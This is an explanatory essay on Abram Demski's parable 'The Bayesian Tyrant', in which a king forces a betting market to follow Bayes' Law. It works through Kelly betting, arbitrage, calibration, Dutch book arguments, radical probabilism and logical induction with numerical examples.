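# The Bayesian Tyrant: Abram Demski's parable of a betting market forced to follow Bayes' Law

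## The story and the ideas it assumes

*The Bayesian Tyrant* is a short story by Abram Demski, a researcher on the theory of reasoning. He published it on 20 August 2020 on LessWrong, a discussion forum about rationality. A king who governs by a betting market forces everyone in it to reason by Bayes' Law, the standard rule for learning from evidence. He loses first the market and then his throne. Demski labels the story a parable about the differences between Bayesian updates, which follow this rule, and logical induction, a newer theory in which a reasoner's beliefs are prices in a market. In the notes after the story, he says its main point is that "Bayes' Law would be a bad law" and that nobody should be required to reason by it.

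### The plot

The King of Estimor, an average kingdom, reads the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, then institutes a "Royalist Futarchy". Futarchy is Hanson's scheme of government, in which citizens vote on what they want the state to achieve and betting markets then determine which policies would achieve it. Its motto is "Vote Values, But Bet Beliefs". In Estimor, the King is the only voter.

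He turns the Seer's Hall, where prophets used to work, into the market. The prophets may stay if they bet on their prophecies. The simplest contract in such a market pays one coin if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Suppose the contract on a grain shortage sells for 0.60. A trader who thinks a shortage is 75% likely expects to get back 0.75 for every 0.60 spent, and buys. A trader who thinks it is 50% likely sells. Buying pushes the price up and selling pushes it down. People read the price at which the two balance as a probability, so a price of 0.60 means a 60% chance of a shortage.

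All goes well at first. The King uses the market to find the tax rate that brings in the most revenue. Early in the season, traders who watch the young crops foresee a grain shortage, so the kingdom has ample time to buy from its neighbours.

The King is an expert Bayesian and likes to wander the Hall questioning the traders. One habit of theirs shocks him. Many of them work out the Kelly bet and then stake only part of it, 80% for example. The Kelly bet, named after the Bell Labs engineer John Kelly, is the stake, as a share of wealth, that makes a bettor's money grow fastest in the long run. For a contract at price q, and a bettor who gives the event a higher probability p, it is

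f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

To see where this comes from, follow the purse through one bet. A bettor who stakes the share f multiplies his wealth by 1 − f + f/q if the event happens and by 1 − f if it does not. Over a long run of such bets the growth rate is p·log(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p)·log(1 − f), and the formula gives the f at which that quantity peaks. (Staking everything each time would give higher winnings on average, but the first lost bet would end the game.)

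With a belief of 0.75 and a price of 0.60, the Kelly bet is 0.15/0.40, or 37.5% of wealth. A trader with 100 coins spends 37.5 of them on 62.5 contracts and ends with either 125 coins or 62.5. The story's cautious traders would stake 80% as much, or 30% of wealth, and end with 120 or 70. They tell the King that they are hedging against mistakes in their own calculations, or reducing volatility. If the belief of 0.75 is right, the smaller stake slows the purse's growth only slightly, from about 5.1% a bet to 4.9%, and if the belief is too high, it reduces the losses. With a true chance of 65%, for example, the full Kelly bettor's purse shrinks by about 2% a bet and the cautious trader's by about 0.6%.

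Then the King notices a man, whom Demski calls the Fool, who runs in and out of the Hall all day making hasty bets and leaves with a heavy purse. The man cannot explain his luck. Spies find him running between the Hall and a tavern, the Dragon's Foot, where people are also taking bets. Whenever the prices of the same bet differ between the two places, he buys at the lower price and sells at the higher one. This is arbitrage, and it makes him money whatever happens. The King is disgusted that anyone should profit without bringing information to the market, so he shuts down all gambling outside the Seer's Hall.

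The Fool comes back and does well again, this time without leaving the building. He has been keeping calibration charts, which record how often events happen when the market, or a particular trader, gives them a certain probability. For instance, events the market prices at 90% happen about 85% of the time, and he bets accordingly. The King is disgusted again, but he concludes that if a man can make money from such charts, the traders are poorly calibrated and so is the market. He decides to make the market rational.

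His instrument is the Bayesian Law, under which every bet must be a Kelly bet on a valid probability. A probability is valid only if the trader reached it by Bayesian updates from a distribution registered beforehand. Bayes' Law itself is the rule that on learning some evidence E, the new probability of a hypothesis H should be the old probability of H given E:

new P(H) = old P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

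Suppose a trader thinks there is a 20% chance of a grain shortage, and believes that a dry spring precedes 60% of shortages and 15% of good harvests. In 100 such years, 20 would bring a shortage, and 12 of those would begin with a dry spring. The other 80 would bring a good harvest, and 12 of those would also begin with a dry spring. Half of the dry springs would therefore lead to a shortage, so a trader who sees one should move from 20% to 50%. The trader could have written down that 50% the winter before. The King demands that everyone do this, filing in advance what kind of information would change their estimates and by how much.

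Most traders leave. The few who remain spend their days feeding data into detailed models of grain and weather. Surprisingly, the Fool is one of them, and he earns so much that he drives some of the others out. His registered distribution puzzles the King because it refers only to numbers that somebody will post on a tree by Mulberry road. The spies trace the numbers to a secretive group whose meetings they cannot get into, and the King has everyone at the meetings arrested for running an illegal gambling ring.

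The Fool denies this. He says that gamblers shut out of the Hall by the Bayesian Law met to compile odds, and that he updated on those odds, bet on them legally, and shared the winnings with the group as consultants' fees. The King orders him away, but the guards take off their helmets and reveal that they are the Fool's comrades. The outcasts had used their own futarchy to predict the King's move, and they carry out a bloodless revolution that same day.

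The exiled King goes to live with a cousin who rules Ludos, in the next valley, where a copy of Estimor's market is still thriving. He asks what he did wrong. The King of Ludos answers that his own kingdom has many markets, that runners between them make them all stronger, and that calibration traders remove their bias. He adds that wise gamblers need foolhardy ones to win from. But he thinks the exiled King's main mistake was that he stopped trusting the betting and burdened the traders with paperwork. Since money flows from the unclever to the clever, the exiled King could have enforced Kelly bets, let the traders choose their probabilities however they liked, and learned from their winnings whether Bayes' Law was the best way to choose them.

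### Dutch books and uncertainty about logic

Readers can follow the plot if they know Bayes' Law and have a basic sense of how betting works. To understand the theory Demski had in mind, they need two more ideas.

One idea the story assumes is the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each acceptable to the person or group taking them but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose somebody will pay 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and 0.55 for a contract that pays 1 if it doesn't. Either price could be reasonable alone, but together they imply probabilities that add up to more than 100%. A bookmaker can sell both contracts for 1.15 and pay out exactly 1 whether or not it rains, so the buyer loses 0.15. If one person buys the first contract and a neighbour buys the second, they lose the same amount as a group. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to defend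 probability theory in the 1920s and 1930s. Someone is vulnerable to a Dutch book if and only if their betting prices break the laws of probability.

The other idea is logical uncertainty. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) explains it with a computer whose program we know but whose output we don't. We may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss that we did not see. To settle that, we have to look at the coin and then use Bayes' Law to update on what we saw. Or we may be unsure because we have not had time to work out what the program does. For example, it might check whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even. This second kind of uncertainty is logical, and we can reduce it just by computing, without observing anything new.

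Ordinary probability theory does not allow the second kind of doubt. By its laws, if A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the digit is in fact even, the truths of arithmetic imply that it is even, so anyone who is certain of those truths and obeys the laws of probability must be certain that the digit is even before doing any calculation. People are not like this, and it would be odd to call them irrational for it. Most people asked for the 10^100th digit of π would give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%, although, as *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) points out, nothing about the digit is random. Mathematicians also assign probabilities to facts about large numbers. Before any testing, a sensible probability that a number N is prime is about 1/ln N, which is roughly 1 in 230 for a hundred-digit number. If dividing N by 3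 leaves a remainder, that probability rises by half, without any new information about the outside world.

### The logical induction criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues use a market to describe what it would mean to handle such doubts well. Every sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the reasoner publishes a list of prices, and the price of a share is the reasoner's probability for that sentence. A slow deductive process proves a few more theorems every day, as if mathematicians were submitting machine-checked proofs to a public database. The reasoner's task is to set good prices well before the proofs arrive.

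Each trader in this market is a rule that, for each day, takes the history of prices up to that day and returns an order to buy some shares and sell others. The rule must be efficiently computable, meaning that the time it takes to produce the strategy for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n. The size of its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because otherwise there might be no price that balances the market. An example is the sentence "my price in this market is below 50 cents". A trader whose orders could jump could buy it at any price below 50 cents, when it is true, and sell it at any price from 50 cents up, when it is false. If the orders change continuously, there is some price between those at which the trader buys and those at which it sells where it places no order.

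Exploitation is a looser notion than a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings in every assignment of true and false that is still consistent with what the deductive process has proved. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all those assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit, so that it makes unlimited money while risking a limited amount. Their example is a reasoner who prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader who buys one share a day. Until the proof comes, the trader is out of pocket by 50 cents for each day so far, which is a finite sum. From then on, it gains 50 cents every day without end.

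A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. A reasoner can therefore lose many bets, as long as no such trader can keep winning forever while risking only a limited amount. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable procedure can meet this standard. For any one trader, there are prices at which it would not trade. The procedure combines more and more traders into one large trader and finds prices at which that trader would not trade, which produces a market that none of them can exploit. They call the procedure "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and most of its good properties appear only in the long run.

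The definition of a logical inductor does not include Bayes' Law. It restricts what traders can earn from the whole history of prices, but gives no formula for getting from today's prices to tomorrow's. Any method of setting prices will do if it keeps traders from exploiting them. It can be proved from this that prices eventually settle down, that the prices they settle on obey the laws of probability, and that the market is well calibrated. It can also be proved that a logical inductor's prices conditional on some sentence are again a logical inductor, for a deductive process that has the sentence as an extra axiom. This property looks Bayesian, but tomorrow's prices need not equal today's prices conditional on whatever the deductive process proves in the meantime. The reasoner also has another day to compute, and may change its prices for that reason alone.

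### The companion essay and the reception

Demski put the case against compulsory Bayesian updating in an essay, *Radical Probabilism*, which he published two days before the story and to which the story points its readers in its opening lines. He expanded it from a talk, and he warns that it assumes a high degree of familiarity with probability theory. The title is the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's name for his own view, and Demski uses Jeffrey's name for the opposing one as well. Dogmatic probabilism is the doctrine that every rational change of belief is a Bayesian update. Demski breaks it into five assumptions:

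- a rational agent has beliefs that change over time;
- at any one moment those beliefs obey the laws of probability;
- the only reasons for changing them are propositions the agent observes;
- once the agent has observed something, it is certain of it;
- observing a proposition leaves all probabilities conditional on that proposition as they were.

A radical probabilist keeps the first two, drops the other three, and requires instead that nobody be able to make a Dutch book against the agent. This allows non-Bayesian updates, which are changes of probability that do not come from conditioning the earlier probabilities on a learned proposition. For example, a trader who lowers his odds after thinking about the weather for another hour, without seeing anything new, may have made a non-Bayesian update.

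Jeffrey seems to have reached this position by refusing assumptions he could not justify. Demski's motive is logical uncertainty, and he says he can't really imagine being very interested in the view without it. He sees logical induction as one detailed way of working out Jeffrey's theory. He gives up the claim that rational beliefs may change in only one way, but he still treats probabilities as degrees of belief, which he takes to be the heart of Bayesianism. LessWrong's *Radical Probabilism* page also describes the view as a newer form of Bayesianism.

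The essay is a better target for criticism than the story. Demski concedes in the notes to *The Bayesian Tyrant* that the allegory did not end up strongly connected to the idea that inspired it, which is that one can weigh hypotheses against each other by Bayes' Law while letting the probabilities within each hypothesis change in some other way. But the story is much easier to read, which helped its reception. LessWrong's moderators promoted it to their curated selection, describing it in the announcement as an excuse to curate the essay a second time in a possibly more accessible form. The September 2020 newsletter of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) listed it in one line as a parable on how logical inductors differ from Bayesians.

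The story came up again in LessWrong's annual review of posts from 2020, in which users voted on which posts had made a significant intellectual contribution. *Voting Results for the 2020 Review* reports that users nominated 400 posts, 121 received at least one review, and 211 people voted. The story's one review came from Ben Pace, who in December 2021 included it among fifteen posts that he thought other voters were underrating. In *Ben Pace's Controversial Picks for the 2020 Review*, he gave it +4, calling it fun and saying that it fleshes out many parts of Bayesian rationality. He also gave the essay +4, and added that the essay might deserve a +9 if he found time to reread it. *2020 Review Article*, another user's survey of the year's posts, describes the story as a simple parable of futarchy that develops the essay's view further.

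## Two trades that use no outside information: arbitrage and calibration

The Fool makes his first two fortunes in Estimor without knowing anything about crops or weather. He makes one from a gap between two prices and the other from a record of how earlier bets turned out. Both times, the King complains that the Fool takes money out of the market and brings nothing to it. The Fool brings no knowledge of grain, but his trades do improve prices.

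### Buying in the tavern and selling in the Hall

Suppose a contract that pays 1 coin if there is a grain shortage costs 0.50 at the Dragon's Foot and 0.60 in the Seer's Hall. The Fool buys one in the tavern and sells one in the Hall, taking 0.60 from a trader there and promising to pay 1 if the shortage comes. If it comes, he pays the trader with the coin he gets from the tavern. If it doesn't, neither contract pays. Either way, he keeps the 0.10 difference between the prices. The trade works just as well if the tavern's odds are worse than those in the King's own market, although when the spies first reported on the Fool, the King wondered whether they were better.

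The Fool's buying raises the price in the tavern and his selling lowers it in the Hall, so each trade narrows the gap. If every hundred contracts move each price by 0.01, the two prices meet at 0.55 after 500 contracts. By then his profit per contract has fallen steadily from 0.10 to zero, and he has earned about 25 coins in total.

The drinkers at the Dragon's Foot may know something about grain even though the Fool doesn't. Perhaps a carter there has seen full barns in the next county, and his selling has helped lower the tavern's price. The Fool's trades carry that information into the Hall's price, so the King, who reads only that price, now sees 55% instead of 60%.

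But if the drinkers know nothing, the Fool makes the Hall's price worse for a while. A trader with good reasons for believing the probability is 60% can then buy at 0.55, which pushes the price back up, and the Fool's next run raises the tavern's price too. The drinkers lose money to people who knew better. Arbitrage gives the two places a single price that depends on the knowledge and money of everyone betting in either of them, but it can't make that price correct.

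### Agreement between reasoners

Demski says in the notes after the story that the running between betting halls represents an attempt to reach agreement between different reasoners. He links it to the "outside view" and "modest epistemology", two names for giving other people's opinions a lot of weight against one's own. He admits that including it is questionable, since it doesn't exactly happen in logical induction, but he kept it because it fitted the allegory so well.

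Logical induction does have arbitrage, but within one market. Garrabrant and colleagues describe two sentences that nobody can ever prove, although it is provable that at least one of them is true. A trader buys ten shares of one at 20 cents and ten of the other at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process proves that at least one sentence is true, the shares are worth at least $10 in every assignment of true and false consistent with what it has proved, even though they will never pay out. A trader can also arbitrage one sentence across different days. If its price kept swinging above and below some level forever, he could keep buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices have to settle down.

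The theory has no runner between two separate reasoners, and its criterion does not require them to agree. Demski later added a correction to his notes, saying that the analogy supports a narrower conclusion, that two markets' prices for the same bet should converge if the bet is eventually settled. This holds in logical induction, where the price of every provable sentence tends to 1 and the price of every refutable one tends to 0. Two logical inductors that share their axioms will therefore converge on whatever the axioms settle, but they can differ forever on other questions. *Radical Probabilism* similarly allows two people to be perfectly rational by its standards and never trust each other's opinions, although they will eventually agree where they get good feedback.

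### The Dutch book against a group

The notes also mention an argument that rational people must start from the same probabilities and differ only in what they have learned since. This is called the common prior assumption, and Robert Aumann's agreement theorem depends on it. According to the theorem, two people with a common prior cannot go on disagreeing once each knows the other's probability, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

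The argument for the assumption applies the Fool's trade to two people instead of two markets. Suppose Anna thinks a shortage is 75% likely and Ben, who has seen the same fields, thinks it is 50% likely. A bookie buys a contract from Ben for 0.55 and sells it to Anna for 0.70. Both are happy with the price, but the bookie gains 0.15 at their joint expense whatever happens. According to the argument, if a sure loss is a sign of irrational beliefs in one person, it is also a sign of them in a group, and the members can protect themselves only by sharing a prior.

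A reader of the story replied with two imaginary bettors, one certain that every coin lands heads and one certain that every coin lands tails. A sensible person would accept a bet on a fair coin that loses 2 coins on heads and wins 10 on tails, because it is worth 4 coins on average. The bookie can cover himself by offering the believer in heads a bet that wins 1 coin on heads and loses 11 on tails. If the coin lands heads, the bookie receives 2 and pays 1, and if it lands tails, he receives 11 and pays 10. Only the believer has bet foolishly, but he and the sensible person are certain to lose 1 coin between them.

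If both believers are present, the bookie can take 100 coins from them on one toss. Anyone who then bets 5 coins that gravity won't disappear belongs to a group of three that has lost at least 95 coins. So anyone who refused ever to belong to a Dutch-booked group could never bet on anything. One blunt comment in the thread was that if my neighbour loses money and I don't, and our affairs are unconnected, I have no reason to care that "we" lost.

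Demski agreed that this Dutch book is less convincing than those against a single person, but he still found it intriguing. His first reply was that neighbours' affairs often are connected. People who sometimes cooperate for mutual benefit form a coalition, and a coalition is weaker if it can't act as one. If Anna and Ben disagree, they should already have bet with each other, for example at 0.625, and shared the 0.15 that the bookie would have taken. Once they have made all the bets they both like, no bookie can profit from their disagreement, and to an outsider they bet like one person whose prior is a mixture of theirs. This reply supports only a weak version of the conclusion, because Anna and Ben can bet as if they had a common prior without changing their beliefs.

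He also denied that the two believers are rational, because they give zero probability to something that could happen and so expose themselves to unlimited losses. The reader thought this was easy to repair by giving the believer in heads a finite budget and an absurdly small probability of tails. The reader then imagined a betting hall with a man called the Idiot, who has an inexhaustible fortune and accepts any bet at any odds. A bookmaker can always offset his bets by betting with the Idiot, so everyone who bets with the bookmaker is half of a Dutch-booked pair. The reader said this shows, at most, that one should bet against the Idiot instead.

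Another objection in the thread was that I would expect to gain if everyone else adopted my prior, but only to lose by adopting theirs. Demski answered that this isn't always so, because I may think somebody else knows better. If Ben believes that Anna has all the facts, he expects to do better by adopting her probability as soon as he hears it. If he trusts her only partly, he might move part of the way. Or both might move to a new probability that isn't a compromise. For example, if each has noticed a different sign of drought, they may both end up above 75%. Demski therefore suggested a weaker assumption, that rational people may start from different priors but would come to agree once they learned each other's priors.

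The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The reader had already granted that if you have reason to respect somebody's judgement, perhaps because they have won a lot of money in a prediction market, then being Dutch-booked alongside them suggests that you have made a mistake. The bookie's profit shows only that Ben and Anna disagree, so Ben's reason to change his estimate comes from his evidence about Anna's judgement.

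### The Fool's calibration charts

Once the King has closed the tavern, the Fool has only the Hall's prices to work with. From his charts he knows that events priced at 0.90 happen about 85% of the time. When the Hall prices a shortage at 0.90, a contract that pays 1 coin if there is no shortage costs 0.10, and he thinks it is worth 0.15. His Kelly bet is

(0.15 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) ≈ 0.056

or about 5.6% of his wealth. With 100 coins, he spends 5.56 on 55.6 contracts. He ends with 150 coins if there is no shortage and with 94.4 if there is one.

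Unlike arbitrage, this trade can lose, and it does so 85 times in 100, but the 15 wins more than make up for the losses. His wealth grows by about 1.2% a bet, so a hundred such bets in a row would typically leave him with 3.4 times his original wealth if the price stayed at 0.10. But his purchases push the price of "no shortage" up towards 0.15, and so push the price of a shortage down towards 0.85, which is how often shortages happen. Once the prices reach those levels, the market is no longer biased and he can't profit from this trade.

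His profit comes from traders who take the Hall's 90% at face value. *Radical Probabilism* describes a similar bet. If things happen 90% of the time when someone says 80%, a bookie can bet with that person at odds of 85 to 15 and profit in the long run. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2014) makes the general point that for any uncalibrated forecaster there are bets that look favourable but lose money. Demski notes that this is not the usual kind of Dutch book, because the bookie has to risk something.

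The King is right that the charts contain no news about the harvest, but they took work to make. If the true frequency were 90%, a record of 100 independent events would typically miss it by about 3 percentage points through chance, so a count of 85 would prove little. With 400 events, the typical miss falls to 1.5 points, and a gap of 5 points is hard to attribute to chance. Everyone in the Hall could have kept such a record, but only the Fool did, and the King gets a better price as a result.

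However, good calibration does not make someone a good forecaster. *On Individual Risk* (2014) describes a hypothetical place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated but misses the obvious pattern.

### Why Bayes' Law does not ensure calibration

To fix poor calibration, the King makes everyone update by Bayes' Law. Suppose a trader bets on whether grain barges will arrive on time. He considers only two possibilities, that 90% of barges are on time or that 70% are, and at first thinks them equally likely. The true rate is 85%.

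By Bayes' Law, each punctual barge multiplies his odds in favour of 90% by 0.9/0.7, and each late one multiplies them by 0.1/0.3. After 100 barges, of which 85 were punctual, the odds are

(0.9/0.7)^85 × (0.1/0.3)^15 ≈ 132

to 1. He is now more than 99% sure that the frequency is 90%, and he prices the next barge at almost exactly 0.90. Further barges only make him surer. Any true frequency above about 81% would lead him to the same place. He has made no mistake in applying Bayes' Law, which only moves his confidence around among the possibilities he started with, and 85% was not one of them. The Fool can go on betting against him indefinitely.

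In a related example from *Radical Probabilism*, someone tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that it is biased towards heads or equally biased towards tails. The evidence keeps returning to an even balance, so their beliefs swing between the two forever, although staying close to 50% would give better predictions.

This may seem to conflict with a theorem that the statistician A. P. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), which says that a coherent Bayesian gives probability 1 to becoming well calibrated in the long run. In *A subjectivist view of calibration* (1982), Kadane and Lichtenstein found that this always holds if the forecaster knows how all the earlier events turned out. Without that feedback, the result is weaker.

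The theorem and the example are compatible because the theorem is about what the forecaster believes. The barge trader is certain that the frequency is either 90% or 70%. If it were 90%, his price would settle at 0.90, and if it were 70%, it would settle at 0.70. He would be calibrated in both cases, so he is wrongly certain that he will be calibrated. *Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) explains the result similarly: coherent Bayesians have to be certain of their own prior, so they can learn something about the events from a record of miscalibration, but it can never lead them to change their method of inference.

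In his abstract, Dawid writes that the theorem has "destructive implications for the theory of coherence". In *On Individual Risk* he points out that a calibration failure discredits the forecaster's whole distribution, because something the forecaster was convinced would happen did not. A person can then throw out the distribution, but Bayes' Law provides no rule for doing so.

Adding more hypotheses would help the barge trader, but Oakes (1985) showed that any given forecasting rule is miscalibrated under some possible process. In this process, the chance of rain each day depends on the forecast and always differs from it. A forecaster can avoid this by adding some randomness to the forecasts. *Experts Don't Cheat* cites a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that such a forecaster can become calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes. The method is not Bayesian, and the added noise makes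 the individual predictions less accurate.

### What logical induction guarantees

A logical inductor becomes calibrated because a trader like the Fool could keep winning against an uncalibrated market. Suppose sentences priced around 0.90 turned out true only 85% of the time. A trader could sell a share whenever the price was in that range and earn about 5 cents a share on average. It could do this forever with limited risk by limiting how many unsettled bets it held at once. This trading rule is easy to compute, so the market would fail the logical induction criterion.

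The exact theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues applies to a sequence of sentences that can be listed efficiently and are all eventually provable or refutable. They look at the sentences priced between two bounds, a and b, and give less weight to prices near the edges of that range, because traders' orders have to vary continuously with prices. If the total weight grows without limit and the share of true sentences converges, it converges to a value between a and b. If the share doesn't converge, they can prove only that it keeps returning to that range, or arbitrarily close to it.

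In their example of a share that never settles, sentences come in clusters of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The sentences in a cluster are all true or all false, depending on whether some very distant digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't compute the digits should give each sentence 50%. But if a cluster of a billion turns out true, the reasoner has given 50% to a billion true sentences, and the chart makes the reasoner look badly calibrated. The same thing could mislead the Fool. If one wet summer ruins the harvest in forty villages, his records show forty failed predictions, though together they are evidence about only one summer.

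The guarantee is stronger when feedback is good, meaning that a fast program can work out how the earlier sentences in the sequence turned out before the market has to price the next one. The average difference between price and truth then tends to zero, even if the share of true sentences never settles. Like most properties of logical inductors, this holds only in the long run, and Garrabrant and colleagues have only poor bounds on how long that is. A real market could pass their test and still be as biased as Estimor's for many years.

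### Could a Bayesian register the correction?

A defender of Bayes' Law can object that the Fool's second trade is itself Bayesian. He observes the market's price just as he might observe a dry spring, so he can treat it as evidence. Suppose he starts out thinking that every frequency from 0 to 100% is equally likely for events priced at 0.90. After he sees 85 of 100 such events happen, Bayes' Law gives him a probability of 86/102, or about 84%, for the next one. He could have written down this whole plan before the first event.

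The objection works against a trader who corrects somebody else's prices, but it is harder to apply to one who corrects his own. In *Radical Probabilism*, Demski says a classical Bayesian has no beliefs about beliefs by default. He can form them only by treating himself as one more part of the world to learn about, which Demski considers problematic in the classical theory. He could add probabilities about his probabilities, but the corrected figures would have a track record too and might need correcting in turn. Demski thinks calibration collapses all these levels into one. Someone who thinks "I've been overconfident in similar situations" and lowers a probability has made a non-Bayesian update, and Demski sees nothing irrational in it.

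A recent theorem shows that a Bayesian can do better than this suggests, at a price. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, studies an ideal forecaster that weighs a huge class of hypotheses by Bayes' Law, including hypotheses that refer to the forecaster's own predictions. One of them might be "copy the forecaster, but wherever it gives 90%, make it 85%". If this hypothesis starts with weight w, then for every possible sequence of outcomes

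forecaster's probability ≥ w × corrected hypothesis's probability

so the correction can never beat the forecaster by more than a factor of 1/w in total. When the truth is 85%, it gains about 1.2% on the forecaster with each event, the same rate at which the Fool's purse grows. If w is one in a million, the forecaster can make the mistake only about 1,100 times before the gain would exceed the limit. Kusum uses this kind of argument to prove that the forecaster becomes calibrated on every sequence, provided that it learns each outcome before making the next prediction and that, as in logical induction, the test gives less weight to forecasts near the edges of each range.

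The theorem relies on a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. It answers at random where a definite answer would lead to a contradiction. No trader in the Hall could have one. Still, the theorem shows that Demski overgeneralizes when he says that Bayesian updates do not help one learn to be calibrated. The updates can help if the prior contains the necessary corrections, but Bayes' Law does not require such a prior.

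A commenter on another of Demski's posts challenged him from the opposite side, pointing out that his argument for calibration relies either on logical induction or on the assumption that a reasoner would notice being miscalibrated. The commenter asked why an orthodox Bayesian who noticed could not do just as well. It is also hard to see how radical probabilism could guarantee more than the orthodox view if it merely drops some of that view's assumptions. Demski conceded that he had contradicted himself, and now calls radical probabilism "mostly a generalization", with some extra requirements of its own. He also said he did not know how versions of the view other than logical induction deal with calibration. So giving up Bayes' Law does not by itself make anyone calibrated. In logical induction, the ban on exploitable prices guarantees calibration, but only if traders like the Fool are free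 to bet.

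## The Bayesian Law and what it forbids

The Bayesian Law requires traders to stake the full Kelly bet. They may change a probability only by a Bayesian update of the distribution they registered.

The rule about stakes is easy to get round. Suppose a trader believes 0.75, faces a price of 0.60, and wants to stake a cautious 30% of his wealth. The rule forbids this because his Kelly bet is 37.5%. But 30% is the Kelly bet for a belief of 0.72, so he can register 0.72 as his response to a price of 0.60 and still stake 30%. The rule about updating restricts traders more, and there is a serious argument for it.

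### The Dutch book against a planned update

The philosopher David Lewis devised the argument, and Paul Teller first published it in the 1970s. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 50% chance of frost in May, and a 60% chance that the apple crop will fail if the frost comes. However, he plans to raise the probability of failure to 80% once he learns of a frost. A bookie who knows this makes three bets with him:

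- In April, the bookie pays him 0.60 for a contract that pays 1 if the crop fails after a frost. If there is no frost, the trader refunds the 0.60.
- Also in April, the bookie bets him 0.10 at even odds that there will be no frost.
- If the frost comes, the bookie sells him, for 0.80, a contract that pays 1 if the crop fails.

After a frost, the two crop contracts cancel out, and the bookie keeps the 0.20 difference between their prices. He loses 0.10 on the frost bet, so he ends up 0.10 ahead. If there is no frost, the crop bet is called off and he wins 0.10 on the frost bet. The trader loses 0.10 either way, even though he thought every bet was fair when he made it.

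If the trader planned to move to 40% instead, the bookie would swap sides on the two crop bets and make the same profit. Talbott's *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology* (2008) gives a similar set of three bets that costs the victim two cents in every case. Only a plan to move to 60%, the figure that Bayes' Law requires, protects the trader. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that nobody can make this kind of Dutch book against a person who plans to follow Bayes' Law.

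Both results assume that the possible pieces of evidence exclude one another. Gallow shows in *Diachronic Dutch Books & Evidential Import* that without this assumption a bookie can exploit the Bayesian too. For example, suppose frost will strike only the north of the valley, only the south, or both, each with probability 1/3. A messenger will then name one place where he saw frost. If he names the north, a trader who updates on "there was frost in the north" rules out the south-only case and gives "both" a probability of 1/2. The trader reaches the same probability if the messenger names the south. So a bookie can buy a contract on "both" from the trader today for 1/3 and sell it back tomorrow for 1/2.

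The trader should have updated on what the messenger said. If the messenger has seen frost in both places and chooses at random which one to report, his report leaves the probability of frost in both at 1/3. A filing in the Hall therefore has to cover how news will reach the trader as well as what the news might be.

### The bookie has to know the plan

Demski objects that the bookie needs to know in April what the trader will do in May. If the trader moved to 40% instead of 80%, the bookie would have to sell at 0.40 what he bought at 0.60. He would also lose the frost bet, for a total loss of 0.30.

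A rational person can make bets at different times that add up to a sure loss. Gallow describes one who pays $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if something is true. New evidence then lowers her probability to 40%, and she pays $0.60 for a bet that pays $1 if it is false. She has spent $1.20 and will get back $1. Her loss is not a sign of a mistake, because nobody could have known beforehand which way the evidence would point. *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency* credits Ian Hacking with noticing in 1967 that a non-Bayesian update does not by itself expose anyone to a Dutch book. The danger comes from following a non-Bayesian rule fixed in advance. Gallow remarks in a footnote that even someone who picks new beliefs at random is safe from this danger.

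So the argument shows that people who know how they will update should plan to do it by Bayes' Law. The King's ordinance puts traders in this position by making them register their plans. Anyone who can read the register knows how a trader plans to react to a frost, and can take his money if the plan isn't Bayesian. The argument therefore supports the King's demand that registered plans be Bayesian, but not his demand that traders register them. Before the Law, a trader who hadn't decided how he would react was safe from this Dutch book.

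Such a trader still isn't free to do anything he likes. Suppose he gives crop failure a probability of 60% today but expects that, after a night's thought, his probability will be 70% on average. A bookie can buy a contract on failure from him for 0.60 and sell him, for 0.70, a contract that pays whatever his probability is tomorrow. In the morning, the bookie sells the first contract back at that price, uses the money to settle the second, and keeps 0.10. The bookie needs to know only the trader's expectation, not his plan. *Radical Probabilism* therefore keeps the requirement that today's probability equal the average of the probabilities one expects to have later. The trader may end up at 80% or 40%, as long as he doesn't expect his probability to rise or fall on average.

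### Changing one's mind by thinking

Demski cares about this freedom mainly because of logical uncertainty, which thinking can reduce without new observations. Suppose the Hall offers a contract on whether 1,000,003 is prime, at a price of 0.15. About one in 14 numbers of that size is prime, so a trader starts at about 7% and wants to sell. Then he checks for small factors. The number is odd, which doubles the probability to 14%. Its digits add up to 4, so 3 doesn't divide it, and the probability rises to 22%. It doesn't end in 0 or 5, so 5 doesn't divide it, and the probability rises to 27%. He now wants to buy, though he has observed nothing new since reading the contract.

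(The number is in fact prime. To prove it by hand, he could try dividing it by each of the 168 primes below 1,000.)

It is hard to say what the trader should have registered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* distinguishes three versions of the relevant law of probability. The weakest requires certainty only about the truths of propositional logic, which follow from the meanings of words like "and", "or" and "not". The second requires it about all logical truths, and the strictest about all necessary truths, including those of arithmetic. Under the strictest version, the trader was never allowed to start at 7%, because he had to register 100% before he divided anything.

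It would be strange to ask the King to enforce the strict version, because he would be rewarding traders for guessing. According to the encyclopedia, somebody who has no idea whether a statement is a logical truth may more reasonably give it 50% than be certain of it, even though giving a logical truth anything below 100% allows a sure loss. To inflict that loss, the bookie may need to know a very complicated piece of logic that the victim doesn't. If the victim has to post odds, she may do better by guessing 0 or 100%, because a guess might be right, while any figure in between is sure to lose.

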